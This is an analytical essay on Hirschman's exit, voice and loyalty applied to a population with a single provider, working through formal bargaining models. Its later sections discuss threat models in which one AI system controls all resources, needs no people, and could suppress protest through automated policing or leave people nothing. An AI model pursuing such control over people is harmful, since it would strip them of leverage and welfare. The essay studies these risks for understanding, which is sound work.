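# Exit, Voice and Loyalty When There Is No Alternative Provider

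## Hirschman's account and the case of a single provider

Albert Hirschman (1915–2012) was a German-born economist who spent much of his career studying poor countries. His short book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when a firm, organization or state they rely on gets worse. Some leave, which Hirschman called exit, as when customers switch brands, members resign or citizens emigrate. Others stay and try to change things, which he called voice, by anything from grumbling to mass protest. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice, and Hirschman wanted each group to pay attention to both. The book was cited more than 30,000 times in fifty years, according to the political scientist Leonard Schoppa in *Taking Voice Seriously*.

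Nearly all the unhappy customers and members Hirschman describes can go somewhere else, or at least complain to somebody else. If a single body supplied everything a population lives on, people might protest more, because protest is all they have, or their protests might get nowhere, because the provider knows they can't leave. Hirschman's account offers support for both possibilities.

### The railway that did not improve

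The book grew out of a puzzle Hirschman had met in Nigeria in the 1960s. Farmers in the north grew peanuts some eight hundred miles from the ports, and railways are at their best carrying heavy cargo over such distances. Yet shippers were switching to trucks, and the railway did not improve in response. By the ordinary logic of competition, the lost revenue should have led managers to fix whatever had driven customers away.

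Hirschman's explanation had two parts. The managers did not much mind losing revenue because they could count on the national treasury to cover the gap. And the shippers who cared most about the service, and would have complained the most, had already switched to trucks. He thought that if the railway had held a monopoly, its failures would have hurt people with a vital stake and no alternative, who would have protested until the government acted.

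Hirschman saw a similar pattern in American schools. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about education are the first to pay for a private one, so the school loses the people most able to say what has gone wrong. Schoppa notes that school officials may welcome the drop in complaints. This pattern weakened the case for the economist Milton Friedman's proposal to give parents vouchers, which would let them express their views "directly" by moving a child from one school to another. Hirschman replied that stating a view is the more direct way to express it, and suggested that Friedman's training as an economist had led him to overlook this.

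### How much protest there is, and how much it wins

Hirschman made several claims about how exit affects voice, and they pull against each other.

Hirschman described voice "as a residual" of exit, meaning what remains when people cannot leave. The fewer the ways out, the more people speak up, and when there is no way out, managers must rely entirely on complaints to alert them to problems. His example was the Soviet press, which for years had printed many complaints about poor goods and service. Soviet buyers had little choice among sellers, so the authorities had to give complaint a larger role than it had in the West. The example is suggestive, but editors under party control decided which complaints to print, and the number of published letters is a poor guide to whether the problems were fixed.

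Hirschman gave better evidence in a 1974 article that reused the book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He described a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which the researchers Orbell and Uno asked residents what they planned to do about problems in their neighborhoods. The answers were either to move or to take political action. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which limited where black families could move. The survey recorded intentions, so it doesn't show whether political action worked.

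Conversely, easy exit weakens voice, especially because the most demanding people tend to leave first, as they did from the railway. Hirschman's 1974 article also cites a study by J. S. MacDonald, which found that in the decade before the First World War, the socialist vote and labor militancy were high in the provinces of rural Italy that sent few emigrants abroad and low in those that sent many. Hirschman concluded that mass emigration had spared the Italian state a good deal of conflict. He may be right, but MacDonald attributed the difference between provinces to land tenure and the organization of farming. If those shaped both emigration and militancy, preventing emigration might not have produced many more strikes.

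Hirschman then added a seemingly opposite claim, that people who complain get further when everyone involved understands that they could leave. Even an unspoken threat to leave gives a manager a reason to listen.

These claims are compatible because they concern different quantities. The Soviet letters and the Columbus survey concern how much people protest, while the point about threats concerns how much a given protest achieves. Hirschman made the same distinction, arguing that the chance to leave makes people less willing to use voice but more able to use it effectively.

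He offered no formal model, but a little notation shows what is at stake. Let $c$ be the exit cost, meaning everything a person loses by leaving. Let $V(c)$ be the amount of protest and $E(c)$ what each unit of protest achieves. What people win by protesting is then

$$R(c) = V(c)\,E(c).$$

As $c$ rises, protest $V$ grows and its effect $E$ shrinks, so $R$ rises only while $V$ grows by a larger percentage than $E$ shrinks. With a single provider, $c$ is so high that nobody leaves. If $E$ falls to zero at that point, no amount of protest wins anything. If $E$ levels off above zero, people with no way out could win more than people with a mediocre one. Game theorists have since used models to try to settle which is right.

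Hirschman wrote that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy or attractive. Schoppa draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same book. In Schoppa's reading, organizations can do well under real competition, where managers watch sales, or under monopoly, where members and managers have to develop channels for complaint. They do badly in between, because enough people leave to relieve the pressure on managers but too few leave to alarm them. Both readings can be right, for different organizations. A political party loses elections when its voters defect, so limited exit keeps its leaders attentive. The Nigerian railway lost nothing its managers cared about when customers left, so limited exit only removed its critics.

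Hirschman argued that people without an exit can still have power. In the standard model of two-party politics, which goes back to the economists Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs, voters are spread along a line from left to right and vote for the nearer party. Both parties then drift toward the center, since voters on the wings have nowhere else to go. But the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, a favorite of the right wing, in 1964, and the Democrats nominated George McGovern, a favorite of the left wing, in 1972. In the 1974 article Hirschman took this as proof that power comes from voice as well as exit, and that people with nowhere to go use voice with special energy.

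Hirschman's point is fair, but it applies less widely than he suggested. A party's wing supplies volunteers, money and convention delegates, and it can withhold all of these without joining the other side. McGovern's supporters had no rival party to move to, but their own party still needed them. A population that its provider does not need is in a worse position.

### The lazy monopoly

Economists usually worry about monopolists who overcharge, but Hirschman worried at least as much about those who want an easy life. He used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organization that has most of its market to itself, performs badly, and is glad to see its most troublesome customers leave. The post office was one of his examples. People who needed speed and could afford it used the telephone or telegraph, while those who couldn't afford it kept relying on the mail. Losing the first group made it easier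 for the people in charge to tolerate bad service.

A lazy monopolist therefore has a reason to let a few likely protesters leave, as a safety valve. Hirschman thought Latin American rulers had done this by encouraging their opponents to go into exile, and he joked that the region's generous right of asylum was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". In such cases, he thought a monopoly that nobody can leave could be better than one that lets some people out, at least for those who have to stay.

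An exit from a single provider that suits only its loudest or richest critics could leave everyone else worse off than no exit at all.

### Loyalty, and what happens to it without exit

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. A loyal member who sees a club or party going wrong stays longer than calculation alone would justify and spends the extra time trying to fix it. Loyalty therefore helps prevent the loss of voice, because it keeps some of the most committed people inside. People also take a loyal member's threat to leave more seriously, because they don't mistake it for a whim.

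In a 1974 critique that Schoppa summarizes, the British political philosopher Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to account for almost any outcome. The criticism has some merit, since we can always say that people who stayed and protested were loyal and that those who left weren't loyal enough. Loyalty explains very little unless we can measure people's attachment separately from their behavior.

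Hirschman pointed out that it makes no sense to speak of loyalty to a body with an unbreakable monopoly, because loyalty postpones exit, and leaving such a body is impossible. People may still love or believe in their sole provider, but an observer cannot tell from the fact that they stay whether they are devoted or resigned.

### Members who leave, members who speak, and members who do neither

In chapter 9 of the book Hirschman sorted organizations by how their members typically react to decline.

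| | Members use voice | Members do not use voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Members leave** | Voluntary associations, competing political parties, firms that sell to a few customers | Competitive firms and their ordinary customers |
| **Members do not leave** | Family, tribe, nation, church, the ruling party in a one-party state that is not totalitarian | The ruling party in a totalitarian state, terrorist groups, criminal gangs |

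The organizations in the bottom row, such as nations and criminal gangs, are all hard to leave, yet citizens often complain about their government while gang members stay silent. Hirschman's explanation was that gangs and totalitarian parties treat leaving as treason and complaint as mutiny. Their members therefore do either only when the organization has declined very far, and by then their reaction is more likely to destroy it than to reform it. Which cell a single provider belongs in would depend on how it treats people who complain, since exit is missing from both cells in the row.

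The table is also hard to reconcile with the idea that voice grows as exit closes, since its bottom right cell holds people who have lost both. Barry's critique explains why. Hirschman had often written as if unhappy members faced one choice, to leave or to speak. Barry said that they face two separate choices, whether to leave and whether to speak, which gives four possible responses. Hirschman had passed over two of these. People can speak out and leave, or they can stay and say nothing even as things get worse, which is called silent non-exit from here on.

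Hirschman later accepted at least part of this. In a 1993 essay, he revisited the fall of East Germany, where departures and street protests reinforced each other. In his dictionary entry *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) describes exit and voice as "not mutually exclusive responses".

A single provider that nobody can leave leaves only two of Barry's four responses, since discontented people must stay and can only protest or keep silent. Silent non-exit is the response to worry about. Hirschman's 1974 article gives a good reason for it: everyone enjoys a better policy whether or not they fought for it, so each person is tempted to keep quiet and let others take the risk. People who seem apathetic often care strongly but hope that somebody else will act.

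In the same pages, Hirschman found hope in the reaction to the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 and the shootings at Kent State University, when people who would normally have treated politics as a chore suddenly wanted to take part for its own sake. He argued that in such moments the burden of protest becomes a benefit, because striving for a public good is the closest available substitute for having it. This would overcome people's temptation to lie low. But by his own account such enthusiasm is unstable and comes in bursts, so people can hardly rely on it to get a ration corrected in ordinary times.

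### One body that supplies everything

From here on, "single provider" means one body that supplies all or nearly all of the goods a population lives on. It could be a government, a company, a camp administration, or an AI system.

This is a stronger condition than monopoly. A Nigerian shipper without access to trucks would have been stuck with the railway, but he got his food and housing from others, so he could complain without putting them at risk. Someone who lives under a single provider has to complain to the same body that supplies their food. Hirschman's monopoly also works well because there is a higher authority to appeal to. The railway's captive customers could have complained to the government, which had the power to replace the railway's managers.

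Nobody has yet lived in a fully automated economy under one allocator, but the possibility comes up in arguments about what advanced AI would do to markets. Some people expect money and prices to survive even very capable AI, since separate actors would still have scarce things to trade and prices would carry information between them. They make an exception for a world where a single AI system plans the whole economy. Others expect that world, because they think the first system to become far more capable than everything else would take control of all resources and have no use for trade. Still others expect several such systems to compete or strike deals with one another. The dispute is mostly about whether prices would survive. Hirschman's question is what a dissatisfied person can do next, and it applies to a planned economy however well the planner calculates.

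### What can differ from one provider to another

Real cases with no alternative provider differ in at least three ways that can vary separately, so treating them all alike would be a mistake.

The most obvious is exit cost. Hirschman admitted in 1974 that he had been wrong to treat exit as more or less costless except where loyalty held people back. A firm that has spent years teaching a supplier to make a special part loses that investment if it switches, regardless of loyalty. His other example was marriage, since whoever leaves has to start from scratch with the next partner. A provider can also raise the cost deliberately. As the 1970 book explains, when an organization punishes people who leave, its members will not even threaten to go, for fear of being punished for it.

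At the other extreme are societies where leaving is easy. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, drew on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's account of the Nambikuara of Brazil. When a Nambikuara chief demanded too much or failed to find food, families left and joined another band. They could do this because there was land and food elsewhere. Hirschman argued that political argument tends to stay undeveloped where people settle disputes by leaving. A legal right to leave has much less effect if there is nowhere to go. Hirschman cited the sociologist Ronald Dore on Japan, where permission to emigrate restrained protest about as much as permission to commit suicide would. The option to leave is credible only when people would prefer it to accepting what the provider offers.

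A provider's dependence is a separate matter, and means how much the provider loses if people leave or stop cooperating. The railway's managers lost very little. According to Hirschman, European rulers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries stood to lose much more once commerce had created forms of wealth that, unlike land, could cross a border, such as money, bills of exchange and ships. A king who frightened the owners of this wealth could lose his tax base, which gave him a self-interested reason for restraint.

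However, a provider that depends on people may force them to stay instead of listening to them. Hirschman mentions the argument, which he attributes to H. J. Nieboer and others, that plentiful empty land encourages slavery where a class of lords already exists. The lords need labor, but the laborers could easily leave and farm for themselves, so the lords use force to keep them.

An automated economy would remove most of this dependence. A provider that needs no workers, soldiers or taxpayers loses nothing when people strike or walk out, but it might still need information. Hirschman pointed out that in services such as day care, the supplier often does not know what good service looks like, and that complaints give it far more detail than customers leaving without a word. A provider without rivals would still have a reason to listen to complaints, if it wanted to serve people well and could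 not find out how in some other way. Some who expect a single AI planner argue that it would have better ways to learn what people want than watching them trade, and it might also have better ways than listening to them complain.

Finally, rules or outsiders may constrain the provider. A court, an election, a foreign government or a donor that funds it can make a provider respond to complaints even when nobody can leave and it needs nothing from the people complaining. Ministers would have played this role for the Nigerian railway. The 1974 article covers a related case in which buyers know so much less than sellers that neither leaving nor complaining protects them, as with medicines. Its remedies are public regulation or a code of ethics among the sellers. Regulation needs a regulator who does not depend on the seller for income, and in a single-provider economy it's hard to say who that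 would be.

Rulers have sometimes limited themselves, partly because repression is expensive. Hirschman proposed, half seriously, that a state can control only two of three things, which are exit, voice and the amount of repression. Fidel Castro wanted neither much open dissent nor an all-powerful secret police in Cuba, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of people leave. Stalin shut off both exit and voice, which led to repression on a scale that Hirschman thought nobody had fully intended. Stalin's successors kept the borders closed but limited repression, and they got more dissent than they had planned for. Hirschman warned against making too much of the rule. It also assumes that repression burdens the ruler, by using up money or loyal policemen or by troubling his conscience. A provider with automated surveillance and police might bear little of this burden, and then it could block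 both exit and voice without facing Castro's choice.

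## What formal models say protest can win without exit

Hirschman left it unclear whether people with nowhere to go win more by protesting or less. Game theorists study such questions by specifying who moves when and what each side gets from each outcome, then working backwards from the end. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, did this for a citizen and a government and concluded that a citizen who can't leave wins nothing. Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) covers any organization with members, and in it people who can't leave can win quite a lot. The models differ in what happens when the two sides fail to agree, and this difference matters only while the provider still needs the people it supplies.

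### One citizen and one government

The game starts after a government has taken something from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax or cutting a service. Clark and colleagues set the value of what was taken at 1 for both sides. The citizen can leave, submit or protest. Leaving is worth $E$ to her, net of what she loses by going, so a high exit cost means a low or negative $E$. Protest costs her $c$, in effort or danger. (From here on, $c$ is the cost of protesting, not of leaving.) The government gets $L$ from a citizen who stays, because she pays taxes, votes for it or lends it legitimacy. $L$ therefore measures how much the government depends on her.

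If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she still has to choose between leaving and staying.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | $E$ | $1$ |
| She submits at once | $0$ | $1 + L$ |
| She protests and the government gives in | $1 - c$ | $L$ |
| She protests, the government ignores her, she leaves | $E - c$ | $1$ |
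| She protests, the government ignores her, she stays | $-c$ | $1 + L$ |

In one example, protest costs 0.2, the citizen has a decent way out ($E = 0.3$), and the government needs her ($L = 2$). If the government ignored her protest, she would get 0.1 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she would leave. The government foresees this and gives in, because giving in brings it 2 and ignoring her would bring it 1. She ends up with 0.8, compared with the 0.3 she could have had by leaving at once.

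Now suppose the government needs her less, with $L = 0.5$. She would still leave if it ignored her, but it gets 1 by letting her go and 0.5 by giving in. She knows a protest would fail, so she leaves without protesting and gets 0.3.

In the last case the government needs her as much as it did at first, $L = 2$, but leaving would make her worse off, $E = -0.5$. After a failed protest she gets −0.7 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she stays. The government gets 3 by ignoring her and 2 by giving in, so it ignores her. Since protest would gain her nothing and lower her payoff by 0.2, she submits without protesting.

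A citizen who will stay even if ignored gains no leverage when the government needs her more. If her loyalty is worth $L = 100$ to the government, it gets 101 by ignoring her and 100 by giving in. Protest works in this game only if $E$, her payoff from leaving, is above 0 and $L$ is above 1. Even then she may not protest, since someone with $E = 0.9$ does better by leaving than by winning 0.8 through protest. Clark and colleagues think this is why rich people under repressive governments often emigrate when they could have made the government back down.

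Clark and colleagues call the citizen's submission in the last case "loyalty", but she has no attachment to her government, so it isn't loyalty in Hirschman's sense. She keeps quiet because 0 is the highest payoff she can get. They acknowledge that this is effectively the same as Barry's idea of silent non-exit. They also explain why Hirschman found such people hard to understand. He thought of decline as an accident that managers would fix if told about it, which makes silence odd. Silence makes sense if the government did the damage on purpose, because there is no point in telling it.

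Silence is therefore poor evidence that people are content or that their government can do without them. A government that depends on its people and one that doesn't will both ignore them if they can't leave. An observer may learn which kind a government is only when people gain a way to leave, as East Germans did in 1989.

Clark and colleagues then let the government decide whether to take the benefit. A government that needs its citizens takes it only from those who couldn't leave, so the powerful rarely have to protest. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family who reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

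People without an exit can still win concessions by protesting if the government isn't sure that they lack one. Suppose people with and without an exit all protest, and the government thinks a given protester would leave with probability $\pi$ if ignored. Giving in is worth $L$ to the government and ignoring the protest is worth $1 + (1 - \pi)L$, so it gives in when $\pi L$ is at least 1. With $L = 2$, an even chance that the protester would leave is enough. Clark and colleagues therefore warn people without an exit not to do anything that reveals this. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't help people under a single provider, which knows they have nowhere else to go.

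The game's bleak result depends a lot on defining exit broadly and protest narrowly. Clark and colleagues count as exit any way of denying the government one's loyalty, including abstaining from a vote, moving savings or working less. By this definition, a woman who cannot emigrate still has an exit if working less would make her better off. She lacks one only if she would not gain by withholding anything. Far fewer people are in that position than are unable to emigrate, but they would include people whose labor nobody wants.

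In the basic game, protest cannot hurt the government in any way that affects its choice. Clark and colleagues leave out the harm protest does to the government because the government bears it whether it gives in or not. That assumption fits a march that is over by evening much better than a blockade, which ends when the government gives in. If holding out lowers the government's payoff by a further $d$, ignoring people who can't leave is worth $1 + L - d$, and the government does better to give in whenever $d$ is above 1. Protest can then work without anyone leaving, but the protesters must be willing to keep going while it hurts them too, and a government that expects them to go home after a week will wait until they do.

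### What people gain by organizing

In Gehlbach's model, the leaders and members of an organization bargain over a policy $x$ between 0 and 1, which gives the members $x$ and the leaders $1 - x$. If the members leave, they get $q_C$ and the leaders get $q_L$. These add up to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to a break. Before any policy is set, the members can exercise voice by organizing, which lowers their payoff by $w$.

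If they don't organize, the leaders make a single offer, and the members take it or go. The leaders offer exactly $q_C$, which is just enough to keep them. If the members do organize, the two sides bargain and split evenly what they would lose by parting, which is $1 - q_C - q_L$. The members then get

$$q_C + \frac{1 - q_C - q_L}{2} = \frac{1 + q_C - q_L}{2}.$$

Organizing therefore pays only if it costs less than the members' half of the surplus, so $w < (1 - q_C - q_L)/2$.

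| Situation | $q_C$ | $q_L$ | Unorganized members get | Organized members get | Organizing pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members can leave, and leaders would miss them | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Members gain nothing by leaving, but leaders would miss them | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Members gain nothing by leaving, and leaders would hardly notice | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

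Closing the exit cuts what organized members get from 0.55 to 0.40, but it also makes them readier to organize, since otherwise they now get nothing. Hirschman described both effects, and the game shows that together they can hurt members. Suppose organizing costs 0.3. Members who can leave don't organize, and they accept the 0.3 they get without it. If the exit closes, they organize and win 0.4, which leaves them 0.1 after the cost. They are worse off than before, although an outsider would see more protest and a better policy.

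In the third row the members' exit option is no worse than in the second, but their winnings fall from 0.40 to 0.025 because the leaders no longer care whether they stay. Gehlbach cites Russia in the 1990s, where workers often quietly put up with long wage delays. Many of the employers who paid late dominated the local labor market and had little to fear if people quit. Workers could expect to win little from such employers, so they had little reason to organize.

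If leaders in the game could change the rules, they would always make organizing harder, because they keep more when members are unorganized. Whether they would also close the exit depends on how likely members are to organize. With the numbers in the first row, leaders keep 0.7 when the exit is open and members are unorganized. With the exit closed, they keep everything if members stay quiet but only 0.6 if members organize. Leaving aside the cost of the closure itself, leaders gain from closing the exit unless the chance of organizing is above three quarters, and they always gain if they can also raise the cost of organizing above 0.4.

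### Where the two games part

A person with $E = 0$ or $q_C = 0$ gains nothing by leaving. She wins nothing in Clark and colleagues' game, however much the government needs her, but she can win 0.40 in Gehlbach's. Schoppa treats the two papers as agreeing that voice has no power without the ability to exit, but Gehlbach's formula implies that it can have power if the leaders would be worse off without the members.

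The games differ in what happens when the two sides fail to agree. In the first, the citizen chooses again after the government ignores her, and she stays because leaving would be worse. The government knows this, so it never fears losing her. In the second, the members leave if the talks break down, even if they gain nothing by it, and the leaders are left with 0.2. Organized members can therefore credibly threaten to end the arrangement. Gehlbach assumes this ability instead of deriving it. He says that any split giving organized members some of the surplus would lead to the same qualitative results. Clark and colleagues make equally strong assumptions in the other direction, since their government can only return everything or nothing, and their citizen can't commit to carrying out a threat.

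I think each game fits some populations better than others. Workers who can't emigrate but who run a country's mines and power stations can stop work together, and if they have savings and trust one another, a ruler has good reason to believe they will hold out. People who would go hungry within days can't make the same threat, particularly if the body they are striking against also supplies their food. The two games differ largely over whether a population can hold out. When the provider does not need people, the games hardly differ, since protesters win nothing in the first and next to nothing in the second.

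### Loyalty as a tax and as a subsidy

Gehlbach also addresses the old complaint that Hirschman's loyalty could explain anything. Loyalty might make leaving more painful, which lowers $q_C$ and works like a tax on exit. Or it might make people more willing to fight for the organization, which lowers $w$ and works like a subsidy to voice.

A tax on exit always hurts the members, because the leaders can offer them less, and if the members are driven to organize, they bear the cost $w$. Love of country that lowers $q_C$ from 0.3 to 0 has the same effect as closing the exit. A subsidy to voice can only help the members, but it does nothing if $w$ remains higher than the value of organizing. In the first row of the table, for example, organizing is worth at most 0.25, so lowering $w$ from 0.5 to 0.3 changes nothing. Once $w$ is below 0.25, the members gain the full amount of any further reduction.

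Loyalty can act as a tax on exit or make it easier for people to organize. Gehlbach suggests telling these effects apart by how leaders treat loyal members. If leaders treat them worse than less loyal members, loyalty is acting as a tax. This test wouldn't be easy to run, because it requires a less loyal group for comparison and leaders who can treat the two groups differently. When nobody can leave the provider, there is no exit to tax, so loyalty can affect the outcome only by making it easier to organize.

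### Schoppa's reply

In 2022 Schoppa objected that both games leave out the most important part of politics, how people come to act together. Clark and colleagues set the problem aside, and Gehlbach assumes that members organize whenever they would benefit. Schoppa argues that people are most likely to organize when they cannot exit.

The argument relies on models in which protesters sacrifice little and succeed if enough people join, but sacrifice more and fail if too few do. Almost nobody or almost everybody may end up protesting, depending on what people expect others to do, and a shock can change everyone's expectations at once. Schoppa borrows Luis Medina's example of a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply water charges by five. People can't do without water or buy it for less elsewhere, so the increase hits everyone at once and nobody can avoid it alone. Schoppa adds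 that protests have often followed increases in the price of gasoline. Social ties can also lead people to protest, and they grow strongest in places that people rarely leave.

This explains why there would be more protest, but a government also needs a reason to respond. Schoppa argues that governments respond because they lack full information and because a gain for citizens isn't always a loss for the government. The dictator doesn't know how far he can go, so he might double the charge, then triple it, and stop at the first signs of organizing, even if the people aren't strong enough to overthrow him. Schoppa cites a 2020 study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage, which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils to hear from their subjects where it was hard to judge how much tax peasants could bear, for example because the soil varied from place to place.

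These arguments support a pattern that Schoppa also finds in Hirschman's book. Responsiveness is high when exit costs are very low or very high, and low when they are moderate, when many people neither leave nor organize. Schoppa uses this pattern to criticize proposals to widen choice in public services, such as those of the political theorist Mark Warren. The article's curves illustrate the argument and are not estimated from data, and Schoppa ends by calling for experiments and observational studies. Gehlbach notes some earlier support, as Schoppa had described a similar U-shape in the likelihood of policy reform in Japan.

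People plausibly organize more when they can't leave, and Gehlbach's condition for organizing implies this too. The claim that the provider then responds is much less general. Schoppa grants that if a government knew everything and lost whatever its citizens gained, protesters would again need a threat, such as rebellion or desertion at the next election.

A provider that already knows what people want learns nothing about their needs from a protest. It may still learn how angry and well organized they are, which the dictator watched for because angry people could overthrow him. The rulers who set up councils wanted the peasants to have enough seed left to plant the following year. A provider that fears no uprising and needs no harvest has no reason to act on people's desperation unless it cares about them. If it doesn't care, a protest may mainly show its police who the organizers are.

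Schoppa's high responsiveness at the no-exit end therefore depends on a provider that needs people, fears them or wishes them well.

### When the provider needs nobody

Full automation would weaken the first two of these. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Autocrats needed educated workers too, and the paper suggests that investment in schooling and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even totalitarian states have needed human police, who come from the population they are told to suppress and can refuse orders.

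Clark and colleagues show how the need for taxes alone can restrain a government. Suppose it raises a tax from 20 to 50 percent, and an investor will move her money away after one year unless the increase is reversed. Keeping the increase brings in one year's tax at 50 percent and then nothing, while reversing it brings in 20 percent every year. Reversing it is better for the government if it values next year's money at more than 60 percent of this year's. The need for taxes can therefore restrain a patient government, but only as long as the revenue comes from people who could move their money away.

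If AI systems produce most of the output, taxes come from their profits. If they also run the administration and the security forces, fewer people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state could predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. In the games, this means $L$ falls below 1, $q_L$ rises toward 1, and organizing gets harder.

Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues take them as a warning. Clark and colleagues are more hopeful about the same literature. In their account, oil money makes it harder for a democracy to emerge but need not harm one that already exists, and it did not undermine democracy in Canada, Norway, Britain or the United States, where democratic institutions were established before the money arrived. Perhaps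 institutions that are in place before full automation would survive it too. But Norway's oil never replaced Norwegian workers, soldiers or civil servants, so its government still needed its people for nearly everything except that part of its revenue.

Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would solve poverty without restoring any of this leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then hold economic power over its people. It could stop paying them, and they would have no taxes to withhold in response.

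Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much an AI must need people before treating them well is in its interest. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share $x$, which is worth $1 - e^{-sx}$ to them, where $s$ measures how productive their resources are. Before AI, they had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their standard of living was $1 - e^{-1}$, about 0.63. They regain that standard with a share of $x_h = 1/s$. If AI has made resources four times as productive, $s$ is 4 and people need only 0.25 of the total to live as well as before.

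The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share $\bar{x}$, which maintains the labor and infrastructure it relies on. If they get less, it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of what it could. The fraction $\theta$ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Now assume that the AI doesn't care about people at all. By going it alone, it gets a fraction $\theta$ of its full output. By working with people and leaving them $x$, it gets $1 - x$. It will therefore never leave them more than $1 - \theta$, and Mohseni proves that a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only when

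$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

With $s = 4$ and an $\bar{x}$ of 0.05, the AI gains from keeping people only if its independence $\theta$ is below 0.75. At 0.8, it would rather work without them and keep 0.8 of its output than give up a quarter of the resources and keep 0.75. The AI's capability doesn't affect this choice, since it multiplies both numbers. Economic growth reduces the share of resources people need. If $s$ is 20, they need only a twentieth, and an AI with an independence of 0.94 would still gain from keeping them. But once $\theta$ reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to leave them anything, however much the economy grows.

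Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them only what keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is worth more to them. If they would have half their old standard of living when talks failed, they end up with about 0.32 instead of 0.63, even if the AI depends on them completely. People who get all their food from the AI would have far less than half to fall back on. Mohseni tried about 16,000 combinations of parameters. The condition for a good deal held in 62 percent, but people did better than before AI, with an AI that did not care about them, in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

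People also have leverage if they can do damage, as with a blockade. If a breakdown would reduce a fully independent AI's output by a fraction $\gamma$ of its full level, the AI would accept a deal that keeps people above their old standard as long as $\gamma$ is greater than $x_h$. With $s = 4$, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Mohseni assumes that the AI's output grows faster than people's capacity for damage, so damage equal to 30 percent of its output would equal only 3 percent once it produced ten times as much. Relying on this leverage is also dangerous, because an AI restrained only by threats would do better with no people around to make them.

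An AI could need people in general without needing any particular group of them. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. So it matters whether suppliers can organize, as it does in Gehlbach's game. It also means that control over chips or data centers protects those who hold it, but not necessarily anyone else. In one worked example, an elite of 5 percent controls what the AI needs and keeps its old standard of living until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Mohseni assumes that everyone else has a weaker bargaining position, and they fall behind much earlier unless the AI cares about them.

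Competition between AIs would raise the human share only to $1 - \theta$, which is zero once people are of no use to any of them. People would still benefit from a rival that was willing to supply them anyway. Similarly, the citizen whose government doesn't need her can leave and get 0.3, even though protesting at home would gain her nothing.

This argument's weak point is that Mohseni assumes, without proving, that the AI's independence will keep growing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people might keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it will be busy with more valuable tasks. New tasks for people might also keep appearing. Mohseni replies that what people add has to be worth more than the share they need to live as well as before. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but nobody knows how long people's contribution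 would remain worth that much. Mohseni also accepts that an AI with no use for people might leave them and their resources alone, in which case they would lose nothing. But a population that had stopped producing its own food could still go hungry.

### A provider that means well

Almost none of this applies if the provider wants people to have what they ask for. In the example of the government that took a benefit, let $g$ replace 1 as the value to the provider of keeping it. When people can't leave, ignoring them is worth $g + L$ and giving in is worth $L$, so the provider gives in when $g$ is negative, meaning that it would rather they had the benefit. Neither its dependence on them nor their ability to leave affects that decision. If $g$ is zero, the provider is indifferent, and the slightest trouble in restoring the benefit is enough to stop it from doing so.

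A little goodwill from the AI may not be enough. Mohseni lets the AI put a weight $\alpha$ on people's welfare and $1 - \alpha$ on its own output, and asks how large $\alpha$ must be for this goodwill to be enough once the AI no longer needs anyone. With $s = 4$, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.80 if the AI gets 10 units of output from all the resources, and above 0.997 if it gets 1,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs. That the required $\alpha$ rises toward 1 depends on the AI always having a use for more resources. An AI whose wants can be satisfied would need a much smaller $\alpha$.

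A provider that has enough goodwill and lacks only information is like Hirschman's managers, who would fix the problem if they knew about it. Gehlbach remarks that leaders with no conflict of interest could simply ask, as New York mayor Ed Koch liked to ask people how he was doing.

Asking works less well when the two sides want even slightly different things. *Cheap Talk with an Exit Option* (Shimizu, 2016) treats voice as a message that takes no effort or sacrifice to send. The sender knows the facts, which lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver decides how to respond. The sender wants a response that is higher than the one the receiver prefers by an amount $b$. If $b$ is zero, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it, even without an exit option. But if $b$ is 0.05, the sender has a reason to exaggerate and the receiver has a reason to discount, so the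 messages can sort cases into at most three grades. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, the messages convey no information.

Even a benevolent provider would have this problem with nearly everyone. It wants to divide goods sensibly among the whole population, but most people want somewhat more than their share for their own families. If everybody says their need is urgent, the provider can't tell whose really is. It could rely on its own records, but they are most likely to be wrong about people whose needs are unusual.

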